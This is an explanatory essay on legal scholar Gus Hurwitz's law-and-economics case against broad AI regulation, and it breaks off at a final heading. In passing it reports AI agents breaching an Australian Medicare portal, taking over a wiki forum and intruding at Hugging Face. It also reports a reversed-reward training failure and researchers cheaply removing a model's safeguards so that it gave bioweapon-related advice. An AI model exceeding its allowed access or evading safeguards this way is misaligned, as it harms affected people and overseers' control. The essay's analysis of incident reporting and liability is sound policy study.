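# Gus Hurwitz's law-and-economics case against broad, precautionary AI regulation

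## Gus Hurwitz's approach to regulating technology

Justin "Gus" Hurwitz is a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School who studies the regulation of technology, especially antitrust and administrative law. In the American debate over artificial intelligence, he holds that the technology does not need its own general body of law, at least for now. His reasons draw on ideas he developed years earlier on other subjects, chiefly data breaches and the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

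Hurwitz came to law from computing. His biography at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank in Portland, Oregon, is titled *Gus Hurwitz* and lists research positions at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a law degree from the University of Chicago, a master's in economics from George Mason University, and work as a trial attorney in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 2007 to 2010. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln announced in *Hurwitz Accepts Offer from Law College* that he would start teaching there in fall 2013, and he later founded the university's Governance and Technology Center. In *Gus Hurwitz on Technology and the Law*, a May 2023 interview for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press, Hendrix (2023) reported that Hurwitz would leave Nebraska at the end of the semester. He is now a senior fellow at Penn and the academic director of its Center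 for Technology, Innovation and Competition. He also directs ICLE's law and economics programs, a post he already held while at Nebraska.

Law and economics studies legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs and benefits that follow. Hurwitz told Hendrix that he looks at most problems through transaction costs and public choice, and that neither is complete. Transaction costs are the costs of finding, making and enforcing agreements. Two neighbours can settle a quarrel about a fence by talking, but a million customers of a careless company can't all negotiate with it, so a court, an insurer or an agency may handle their problem at lower cost. Public choice is the economic study of politics, which assumes that officials, companies and advocates follow their own incentives. Someone trained in both will ask which institution could deal with a problem at the lowest cost, and who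 stands to gain from a proposed rule as written.

Much of what follows depends on when the law intervenes. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a business must meet before or while it makes or sells its product, as when a city licenses a restaurant and inspects its kitchen before it opens. Ex post law responds after harm or wrongdoing, as when a diner who gets food poisoning sues. Inspection can prevent the illness, but the city has to know beforehand what a safe kitchen looks like. A lawsuit is based on what went wrong in an actual kitchen, but it comes after the diner is ill, and it works only if the diner can prove the cause and the restaurant can pay. The prospect of a suit also makes cooks more careful, so ex post law prevents some harm too.

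### Antitrust, non-competes and the case for more litigation

In the 2023 interview, Hurwitz called antitrust law a "scalpel", a tool for one set of economically defined problems. He accepted that a society might reasonably dislike market structures that antitrust leaves alone, such as markets where efficient large firms crowd out small ones. He proposed dealing with those through other laws.

His example was non-compete agreements, which stop an employee from leaving to work for a rival. The FTC had proposed a nationwide ban on them in January 2023. Hurwitz objected that the Labor Department, the National Labor Relations Board, Congress and most state legislatures already dealt with relations between employers and workers, and that many states had statutes on non-competes. He also thought the agreements varied too much for one rule, since some almost certainly do harm, some are useful, and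 he could not say which a great many were. He thought a victory for the FTC would distort antitrust precedents, and a defeat could strip the agency of the power to bring a narrower and better case later. A federal court in Texas set aside the final rule in August 2024, holding that the FTC lacked authority to issue it.

While Lina Khan chaired the FTC, Hurwitz called the agency a "train wreck", but he had some sympathy for one of her main complaints, that the antitrust agencies litigate too little. He said that because so few cases reach judgment, much of what antitrust lawyers take for law is folk knowledge they pass among themselves.

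These positions seem less odd together given his view that good rules develop through court cases. A judge looks at one agreement, one employer and one labour market and decides whether that agreement did harm. The next judge starts from that decision. After enough cases, a lawyer can tell a client which agreements are safe, without anyone having needed to know the answer at the outset. A national ban, by contrast, requires the agency to be right about every occupation at once. Keeping antitrust narrow helps judges because they can test whether a practice raised prices or cut output, but have no comparable test for whether an economy has enough small firms. The process depends on people bringing lawsuits, a point on which he and Khan agree.

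Khan and Hurwitz also disagree about which suits to bring. Khan wanted big cases; Hurwitz expected her to lose them and said that an agency hoping to shape precedent should be winning. This is in slight tension with his own theory that close cases are the ones that teach courts and companies where the legal line is. An agency that brings close cases has to expect to lose a fair number of them, and those losses also set precedent.

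### Data breaches: settlements, liability and insurance

The theory predates the interview. The United States has no general data-security law, so from around 2000 the FTC filled the gap with its power to police "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It brought many cases against companies that had lost or mishandled customer data, then pointed other companies to the outcomes as guidance, calling them its "common law" of data security. In his lecture slides *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, Hurwitz (2015) counted more than fifty deception cases and more than fifty unfairness cases, almost all of which had settled. In *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, Becker (2020) later found that all but one of the unfairness cases had ended in consent decrees, which are negotiated orders that don't rule on disputed points of law.

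Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (Iowa Law Review), argues that such a collection of settlements lacks the features that make common law legitimate, and that it raises due process problems because companies get no fair notice of what the law requires. In the slides, he explains that common law is a "positive externality", a benefit to people outside the transaction. Opponents in a close case take it to a neutral judge who has heard many others. The judge decides and gives reasons, and people outside the dispute learn from them. A settlement doesn't provide this lesson, because it records what the agency asked for and what one company would sign, and a company may sign simply because fighting costs more. *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market by a co-author of Hurwitz's ICLE colleague Geoffrey Manne,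 makes much the same complaint, noting that common law develops gradually, with each decision building on earlier ones.

Hurwitz had some judicial support. In a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court agreed that earlier consent orders were of little use to a company trying to work out what the law required, though it let the FTC's suit go ahead. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that reviewed forty-seven FTC cybersecurity cases, viewed the orders more favorably. It found that they combine general and specific obligations in a way that can last through changes in technology. That is a fair reply to the charge that the orders give poor guidance, but it does less to answer the objection that no neutral judge tested them.

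Hurwitz instead recommended that the FTC treat a company's lack of an affirmative data-security policy as an unfair practice in itself. This is surprising from a critic of ex ante rules, because it would impose a duty, though a light one, that companies must meet before any breach occurs.

Hurwitz went much further in *Cyberensuring Security* (2016), a discussion draft from the same year, which starts from the failure of ordinary lawsuits over data breaches. A victim must show who caused the harm, that this particular breach led to the loss, and that the loss is of a kind courts recognise. Software makers blame installers, installers blame the network, and all of them disclaim liability in their contracts. The attackers are usually beyond reach and unable to pay for the harm even if a court ordered it. The FTC stepped in, but in his account its message reached mainly lawyers and security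 professionals at larger firms, who already knew most of it.

His remedy was strict liability, under which a company that suffers a breach pays for the harm to others even if it was careful. In the draft's example, a product carries a one-in-ten chance of a $500 loss, an expected loss of $50. Under negligence law, which makes people pay only for carelessness, a sensible company spends up to $50 to remove that risk. The limit is the same under strict liability, since it would still be foolish to spend $60 to avoid $50, but the company also bears the losses that were not worth preventing, which negligence law leaves with the customer. The company sets aside $50 per unit to cover them and adds it to the price, so every buyer in effect pays a small insurance premium.

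This is why the draft focuses on insurance. Hurwitz wanted Congress to create a federal right to sue and the FTC, or another agency, to publish a schedule of damages. A company without adequate cyber insurance would owe a multiple of the scheduled amount, while an insured one would owe only the actual loss. Insurers would then have good reason to audit their clients, teach them good practice and collect data on breaches that nobody else had. The argument depends on transaction costs, which are far lower when a few thousand companies buy cover than when all their customers assess every website they use.

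He quickly dismissed the standard worries about insurance. Insurance can make people careless, but he argued that customers had almost no control over the security of their data anyway. He was more candid about other obstacles in the draft's unfinished notes: little actuarial data, uncertain legal exposure, and correlated risks, where one flaw in a popular program hits thousands of policyholders at once. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, also identify market dynamics that limit what insurers can do for security, though they allow that private insurance could serve public goals.

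In the draft, Hurwitz concluded that existing law had failed and asked for a new statute. This matters for his later argument about AI because his preference for ex post law depends on that law working. Where victims could not prove their cases, he was willing to have Congress rewrite liability rules and give an agency a substantial role.

### Teaching law to engineers

According to *Gus Hurwitz*, a biography from the technology-law centre Silicon Flatirons, Hurwitz's main task at Penn is to build programs between the engineering and law schools. He argues that society gains much more from teaching engineers a little law and policy than from teaching lawyers a little engineering.

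Part of the reason is that the basics of legal thinking are simple and most engineers have never learned them. The other part is Hurwitz's view, given on a panel released as a *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson, 2025), that students who go to law school with an interest in technology tend to think that it does harm and that law is the cure, whereas people who believe in the technology go off to build it. He estimated that teaching the builders brings 85% of the benefit for 15% of the work. That figure is a rule of thumb from his experience as a teacher, and he offered no data on the attitudes of either group.

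Hurwitz first wants engineers to learn that law does not work like code. Engineers expect to find the specification in a statute, build to it and be safe. But legislatures change statutes, courts read words in ways the text alone would not suggest, and provisions that judges have struck down can stay in print for years because nobody deleted them. Neil Chilson, a former FTC official who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, gave a longer explanation on the panel, and Hurwitz endorsed it. Chilson said that programmers train on systems they can take apart and debug, so they assume a law will do what its drafter intended. He has them play a state attorney general or an established company and look for ways to abuse a bill.

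This is a sound warning against hasty AI statutes, but it applies just as much to the general law Hurwitz prefers. A developer cannot tell from negligence law what a court will later consider reasonable care, and Hurwitz himself criticized the FTC for this same lack of notice.

### The record on AI and the argument in outline

Hurwitz has made most of his comments on AI in talks and interviews, and the International Center for Law & Economics lists them that way. Its notice *Gus Hurwitz on AI Regulation* announces a podcast appearance about the AI companies' commitments to Washington and the European Union's efforts to spread its rules abroad. *Gus Hurwitz on the Ivory Tower and AI* points to the 2025 panel, where he gave his fullest statement on AI. The panelists, speaking at a conference on technology and abundance, largely agreed with one another, and nobody pressed the opposing case.

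Most of Hurwitz's signed writing is about subjects other than AI. His posts on Truth on the Market include a series on competition rulemaking at the FTC and older pieces on data caps and rural broadband, but no signed post setting out his case on AI has been found. ProMarket's page on him lists articles on the non-compete ban and conservative antitrust. The Federalist Society mentions his work on an AI standardization project with Seoul National University. In comments stating its institutional position to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics asked Congress to displace state laws on the design and training of AI models while leaving general consumer-protection law in force.

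Hurwitz has also come to rely much more on existing law, though he favored waiting in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023 he told Hendrix that lawyers debating how defamation or copyright law applies to generative AI were taking the questions in the wrong order, because society first had to decide what it thought of the technology and what limits it wanted. By 2025 he was citing existing law as a reason not to have a separate AI policy.

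Hurwitz has never laid the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Existing law already covers most of the harms that worry people. Earlier inventions grew up under tort law, intellectual property law and sector regulators, without a "transistor policy", and many new AI statutes forbid what was illegal before.
2. Precaution is a poor starting point while the effects of AI remain uncertain. The precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Hurwitz would start from the benefits, restrict at the margin, and ask of any alarming count of incidents what the denominator is.
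3. Early rules tend to favour established companies, which help to write them and gain when newcomers find it harder to compete. He reads the call for regulation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly in this light.

Conclusion: lawmakers should not, at this point, create a general body of AI law.

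## Existing law and the case for a separate AI law

On the September 2025 panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Hurwitz introduced his first premise by asking why there should be an AI policy at all. He didn't think there had been a "transistor policy" when Bell Labs developed the transistor, or a "steam engine policy" in James Watt's day. Existing law still applied to both inventions. Steam engines were subject to intellectual property law and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) heavily regulated AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs.

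Hurwitz limited the claim to the present. He said that large statutes such as the Copyright Act tend to come when a crisis brings interest groups together, sometimes after decades of discussion, and that legislators often respond badly even then. He regards the current AI debate's messy mix of separate worries as useful. He thinks lawmakers are hurrying because many regret Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Chilson made the related point on the panel that AI has uses in every field, and that the harms people suffer change much more slowly than the technologies that cause them.

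Neither the steam engine nor the transistor had a general statute of its own, but both were closer to ex ante regulation than the examples suggest. Steamboat boilers kept exploding under the general law, so in 1838 Congress required inspections and made an explosion evidence of negligence. In 1852 it added pressure tests and licences for engineers and pilots. This partly supports Hurwitz's case, since Congress waited about seventy years after Watt's first steam engine patent and regulated steamboats, not steam engines in general. But it did eventually decide that lawsuits were not enough. The transistor came out of one of the most closely regulated companies in the country, and Hurwitz himself noted that Bell Labs worked in partnership with the Defense Department.

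### How many AI laws repeat existing law?

Hurwitz also said that most of the AI laws states are passing make it illegal to use AI for something that is already illegal. He put the share at "like 90%", a spoken estimate for which he cited no count.

The closest thing to a count is *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients. By late November 2025, states had enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills. Of these laws, 110 (81%) put no duties on private companies that build AI or use it in their business. That share measures something different from Hurwitz's figure, though the two sound close. Nineteen of the 110 bind only public bodies, such as a California law that makes police disclose when they have used AI to write a report. Another 26 have no mandates and instead do things like set up a task force or allow tests of self-driving cars. The remaining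 65, or 48% of all the enacted laws, restrict or penalise particular uses of AI.

Even those 65 don't all repeat existing law. Utah's statute fits Hurwitz's description best, because under it a person who commits fraud with AI is still guilty of fraud, but it also requires some professionals to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The most common subject is deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that over half the states have restricted deceptive AI-generated campaign material or required disclaimers on it. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's versions because they could deter constitutionally protected parody and satire. Both laws went well beyond conduct that was already illegal.

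Other counts give different shares because they start from different sets of bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) covers only the 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI. The vast majority of these impose obligations on industry, according to the forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). Steven Adler, in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* (2025), estimated that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that roughly 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for AI developers. Adler's 90% happens to match Hurwitz's number, but it does not measure whether the conduct was already illegal.

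Hurwitz is right that few state laws regulate how companies build AI, but the counts don't support his claim that nearly all of them are redundant. The count of 136 laws also gives California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, the same weight as a Mississippi law about a task force. The low number of binding laws can also support the other side. When Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Adler used that number to argue that state bills posed little threat to innovation. States are still introducing bills. The Free State Foundation, in *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), reported more than 800 in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 20, 2026, and complained that lawmakers had had little chance to study the costs and benefits.

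### Old wine in new bottles

In 2023 Hurwitz was less favorable to existing law. He told Hendrix that lawyers applying it to generative AI were putting "old wine" into new bottles and that, except possibly on Section 230, society needed to settle on guardrails first, because the technology might be transformational and nobody yet understood it.

The two positions are more compatible than they first seem, because existing law can apply while the question of how society should govern AI remains open. In the same interview, Hurwitz described working out how current law applies to AI as "nuts and bolts lawyering" that companies need. A company whose chatbot can defame people, for example, should know that it may be sued today. But he objected to treating this work as an answer to the larger question.

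His reasons for waiting are harder to reconcile. In 2025 he compared AI with the transistor, which suggests that its problems will be familiar, but in 2023 he thought AI might be unlike anything lawyers knew. If it is, the history of earlier inventions is weak evidence that existing law will be adequate. A society that hasn't decided which guardrails it wants can't be sure it already has them, and legislatures are one of the places where it decides. Hurwitz seemed to accept this in 2023, when he said it was ultimately good that so many ideas for technology laws were in circulation. The state AI bills he criticized two years later are part of the same process.

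Hurwitz's argument is strongest as a case for relying on existing law temporarily, but that law still has to make companies careful in the meantime.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives a standard law-and-economics framework for deciding when the threat of lawsuits controls a risk well and when a regulator should set rules beforehand. In his account, the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell expected most serious risks to need a mix of liability and regulation.

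One argument for liability is that developers know their own models better than legislators do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors, the software, the condition of local roads and how much risk people in different places will tolerate. Developers' knowledge is also limited, since some of what their models can do surprises them.

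Liability is also usually cheaper to administer. Courts spend money on a product only after someone sues, whereas a licensing agency must review every product, including the many that would never have hurt anyone. The saving is smaller when accidents are hard to explain. Dickinson gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. He writes that even a detailed investigation like the one that followed may not establish whether the cause lay in human oversight, the programming of the sensors or the AI system as a whole.

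Liability does much worse when the injurer can't pay. Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in assets, and its product has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. A precaution that costs $100 million would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to society | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
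| Expected cost to the company | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The precaution would cost $100 million and save society $250 million, so the company ought to take it. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so it would save only $5 million itself, and if it cares only about money it won't take the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Neither higher damages nor a better judge would change its decision. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had about $20 billion to lose, because half a percent of $20 billion is $100 million. The largest technology companies have that much, but a start-up with a powerful model may not.

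Hurwitz's 2016 proposals on cyber insurance would help here only if they were changed. Multiplied damages for uninsured companies threaten a company that can pay them, but a company that can't pay $50 billion loses no more if it owes $150 billion. Such a company would also have no financial reason to buy full coverage, since a fair premium would be $500 million and its own expected loss is $10 million.

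If the law required cover for the full $50 billion, an insurer that could check whether the company had taken the precaution would lower the premium from $500 million to $250 million. The company would then be willing to spend $100 million on the precaution to save $250 million. Cover of $10 billion would not be enough, because the precaution would then save the company and its insurer only $55 million between them. However, compulsory insurance is an ex ante rule, and insurers would have to price a disaster that has never happened. If they overestimated the risk, their premiums could drive a useful product off the market.

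Lawsuits also deter harm only if victims bring them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to the news site Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

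For about three months, then, neither the Australian government nor any patient who relied on it to learn of the breach could have sued. After September, a lawsuit was at least conceivable. A second difficulty is that damages normally depend on the size of the loss, so a successful suit over a minor loss does little to discourage the next breach, which could be much worse. Hurwitz's schedule of damages would help victims who know about a breach but can't prove their losses, though not people who never find out about it.

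American law has dealt with part of this problem. Every state now requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of their personal data leak. But legislatures had to write those laws, beginning with a California statute that took effect in 2003. These laws made lawsuits more practical by adding a specific duty to the general law, and a duty to report AI incidents could do the same where no personal data has leaked.

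### Arguments for regulating AI itself

Several legal scholars think these weaknesses justify a separate body of AI law. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin expect courts to lack resources, victims to struggle to trace harm to a wrongdoer, and penalties to be slow and too small. They want regulators to oversee how companies design, train and test AI systems, and suggest requiring companies to get approval before developing a new system or using one in a new context. They also favour a precautionary approach to catastrophic risks.

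Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment that is a good test of Hurwitz's point about conduct that is already illegal. Researchers at MIT took a language model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million and spent about $200 removing its safeguards. The altered model gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Releasing such a virus is already a crime, so a law against releasing it with the help of AI would add nothing. But a prosecutor can punish the culprit only after the crime, and by then the developer has already made the advice cheap to obtain. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting the instructions is not the hardest part of making such a weapon.

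Arbel and colleagues also cite an OpenAI training run in which a bug reversed the reward. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Arbel and colleagues would treat this as a major accident, but nobody could have sued over it, because nobody was hurt. The researchers published the mistake themselves, though a company with more to hide might not have done so.

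Both examples support some oversight of the most capable models. They offer less support for a rule requiring approval of every new use, which would cover a hospital's scheduling tool as well as a system that can help design a virus. Such a rule would also require one regulator to be right about many different activities at once, which was Hurwitz's objection to the national ban on non-competes.

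Sharma shares some of Hurwitz's doubts about government, arguing in the *Washington University Law Review* that it lacks expertise, moves slowly and is vulnerable to regulatory capture. But Sharma is equally doubtful about litigation, because plaintiffs have trouble proving a harm that courts recognise and establishing their right to sue, and Section 230 may block their claims. Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, as states license doctors. Engineers would have to complete training, follow standards set by their profession and answer to its tribunals, which would have the power to end their careers.

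Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some. An engineer who could lose a licence over such work would have had a reason to refuse it. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma thinks the field would develop them by becoming a profession.

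Sharma and Hurwitz both want to influence the people who build the technology, but Hurwitz would do it by teaching them. Licences also tend to protect the people who hold them, a risk Sharma acknowledges. Dickinson describes a 1901 Minnesota law that required licences for elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The operators' union wanted to keep unlicensed people out of the job.

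Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) raise the objection closest to Hurwitz's own concerns in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They say that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries, just as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make later work harder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

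Those were existing powers, and the way officials used them should worry Hurwitz. He criticized the FTC for making policy through settlements untested in court, and these negotiations gave other companies even less guidance. Relying on existing law can therefore give officials more discretion without producing more court decisions. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. Clear statutory duties might reduce that discretion, but the new agency could also make policy through settlements, as the FTC did.

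### How far can general law adapt?

Dickinson gives the fullest defense of relying on general law. He thinks legislators should rarely write rules for a particular technology, because courts can usually apply old principles to new facts. The argument is his own, though he teaches at Nebraska, Hurwitz's former university, and thanks participants in an ICLE meeting for comments.

His clearest example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Although no person wrote that statement, liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. Decades ago, a Georgia court applied defamation law to a telephone directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On this view, an AI company is liable if a defective design led to the false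 statement, or if the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it. On deceptive website design, Dickinson cites a 2020 article in which Hurwitz argued that the FTC's existing powers cover most harmful practices. That article supports Hurwitz's first premise, although it is not about a general AI law.

Accidents are harder because nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems made a self-driving car swerve to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. Dickinson admits that the usual ways of finding fault work poorly in such cases, and he offers several older tools. Courts could apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which they presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning, a federal judge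 let the claims proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug. Courts could also impose strict liability, or adopt the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

This is a good answer to the complaint that victims can't prove fault. It is less convincing as a defence of leaving the law alone, because strict liability for AI accidents would be a substantial change whether a court or a legislature made it. The tools also depend on the victim knowing about the harm and the defendant being able to pay.

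Where nobody is at fault, Dickinson prefers private insurance, like the policies people already buy for car accidents and medical bills. These policies compensate victims, but they don't give a judgment-proof developer any more reason to be careful. If the victims' insurers paid out $50 billion and then sued the company in the earlier example, they could still collect only $1 billion.

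## Precaution when the risks are uncertain

The precautionary principle is one argument for restricting a technology before it causes harm when lawsuits would come too late or recover too little. Its weak form holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying reasonable protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment adopts this form but limits it to "cost-effective" measures, so a government can still weigh a rule's costs. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so that nobody may introduce a technology until they have shown that it is safe.

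Both forms appear in AI policy. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that the European Union's version counts the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on it. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that adopts the strong form. The bill calls for preventive action under uncertainty and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce an innovation.

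The strong form is flawed because rules can do harm too. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, which regulation helped make too expensive to compete. They think the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. A regulator who had to prove those rules harmless before adopting them would have failed. The weak form largely avoids this problem because it lets regulators consider a rule's drawbacks. Hurwitz mentioned the principle only in passing in 2023 and didn't say which form he meant, but most of his reasons for not starting from it are mainly objections to the strong form.

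### Hurwitz's reasons for starting elsewhere

Hurwitz told Hendrix that technologies often have good and bad uses, and that it is usually impossible to get only the good. End-to-end encryption, which Hendrix raised in the interview, protects dissidents and hides criminals from the police. A ban would take it away from both. This is a good reason to punish bad uses rather than restrict the product, but it doesn't show whether the good outweighs the bad for any particular technology.

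Hurwitz illustrated the danger with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity outlaws "thinking machines" in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. He wondered whether political debate was moving in the same direction. He worried that people were discussing so many prohibitions that lawmakers could not separate the harmful uses from the useful ones, though he didn't expect anyone to propose outlawing technology as such. Three years later, the comparison looks overdrawn. Most of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 put no duties on private companies, and Winter and Bullock see no realistic near-term chance of a treaty against developing the most advanced AI.

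Hurwitz also observed that every new technology has caused a scare, very often about children. Dickinson makes the same point about novels, comic books, film, radio, cable television and video games. Using the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panic, Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The examples are real, but they don't show what share of warnings about new technology turn out to be false. Public-health researchers were right to warn about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States took decades to remove it from ordinary cars.

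Hurwitz conceded that the recent alarm about social media was partly justified. He said there was plenty of evidence that social media "aren't great for kids" and that they were changing how people develop in "really scary ways". He added that they also greatly help many children, especially marginalised ones, and that researchers need to measure both effects. He disliked the idea of a ban and mentioned education and more parental control as alternatives. By his account, then, some of the evidence of harm arrived after many children were already using the services, the kind of delay that precaution is meant to avoid.

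On a 2025 panel that Frazier and colleagues recorded, Hurwitz traced legislators' rush to act on AI to Section 230, which gives online platforms legal immunity. He said many legislators feel they "missed the boat" on the internet in the 1990s and are now acting without knowing what they want to do. He did not say whether he shared their regret.

Section 230 is an awkward precedent for both sides. It was an early, technology-specific statute that removed liability that courts might otherwise have developed case by case. Someone who regrets it has a reason to leave the general law in place, as Hurwitz recommends. But Congress has made only one significant exception to the immunity in thirty years, for sex trafficking in 2018, so legislators may reasonably doubt that they can correct an early mistake later.

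Hurwitz's last complaint was that academics and advocates in technology policy, like the law students he described, mostly entered the field because they think technology does harm. They therefore ask how to design it safely, whereas he would start from its benefits. The starting point affects who has to produce the evidence. But people's reasons for entering a field don't show that they are wrong about it, and engineers who profit from a product have their own reasons to expect it to do good.

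### "What's the denominator?"

Hurwitz's test for claims of harm is more useful than his account of the people who make them. He told Hendrix that if he ever got a tattoo, it might be the question "what's the denominator?" A headline that 800 bad events happened last year gives only the numerator. He said policy should not change because of a terrible event that will never happen again, but a moderately bad one that happens 100,000 times a day and affects most of the population deserves attention.

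By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A useful incident rate would divide that count by the number of comparable runs over the same period, meaning tasks in which an agent had the tools and the opportunity to exceed its instructions. Including millions of ordinary chatbot conversations would make the rate look smaller but add no information about agents.

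Agents misbehaved in 1% of such runs if there were 1,900 of them, but in only one in a million if there were 19 million. Even the lower rate might not be reassuring, because a company whose agents carried out 100 million such tasks a day would have about 100 incidents daily. OpenAI has the records needed to calculate the real rate. Outsiders can't calculate it, and they don't know how many agents took part in even the best-known incident, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Shepparton News reports that OpenAI did not give the number.

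The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain too. OpenAI chose not to disclose one incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Researchers who documented the episode reported more than 15,000 edits, which could be counted as one case or as thousands. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found several more affected websites, which they attributed to agents apparently built by OpenAI.

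METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its database *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly on public reports. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. A rising count could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, or that people are looking harder for incidents.

Under Hurwitz's test, 19 cases alone do not justify a sweeping law. Without a known denominator, they can't show whether the problem is large or small, and the companies best able to supply that number may have little reason to do so.

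### Reporting before anyone sues

If policy should follow evidence that private companies hold, lawmakers may have to require those companies to disclose it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this to a limited extent by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. This duty is an ex ante rule, but it is much lighter than a licence because a company doesn't need the state's permission to build or release a model.

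SB 53 alone would not be enough to answer Hurwitz's question. Its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that injures nobody may fall outside it. The state would also learn how many reportable incidents occurred, but not out of how many runs. Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because airlines report how much they fly as well as when something goes wrong, and an AI law could require similar reporting.

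Companies can publish such figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its 19 cases, but a company that does so looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Requiring every large developer to publish them would reduce that disadvantage. It would also give companies a reason to look less carefully, since they would have to report whatever they found, so a reporting rule probably needs some check on whether companies are monitoring their own systems.

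Hurwitz's academic work offers some support for rules like SB 53, though neither of his two long discussions of AI deals with it. In *Regulating into Uncertainty*, a 2020 working paper that is not about AI, Hurwitz and Manne argue that regulators often lack the information they need and should design rules to produce it. They borrow the economist Israel Kirzner's hypothetical of traffic lights that reset their timing each day based on the previous day's traffic. One of their categories of regulation is meant mainly to generate information for later rules. *Pigou's Plumber*, an ICLE-listed article on the same theory, argues that agencies are typically in the best position to generate and use such information.

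In one of their examples, the Federal Communications Commission suspended two rules for 60 days in October 2000. The rules made broadcasters offer airtime for replies to political editorials and personal attacks. The agency asked stations to report what they did during the suspension, so that it could decide whether to keep the rules. A week later, a court ordered the agency to repeal them because it had repeatedly failed to justify them.

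That experiment lifted a burden in order to gather information, whereas SB 53 imposes one, so the paper doesn't commit Hurwitz to supporting California's law. Hurwitz and Manne also warn that companies may game such a system by changing their behaviour to avoid producing data that would trigger a stricter rule. Even so, anyone who accepts their theory would find it hard to object to reporting duties merely because they apply before a lawsuit.

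### The value of waiting

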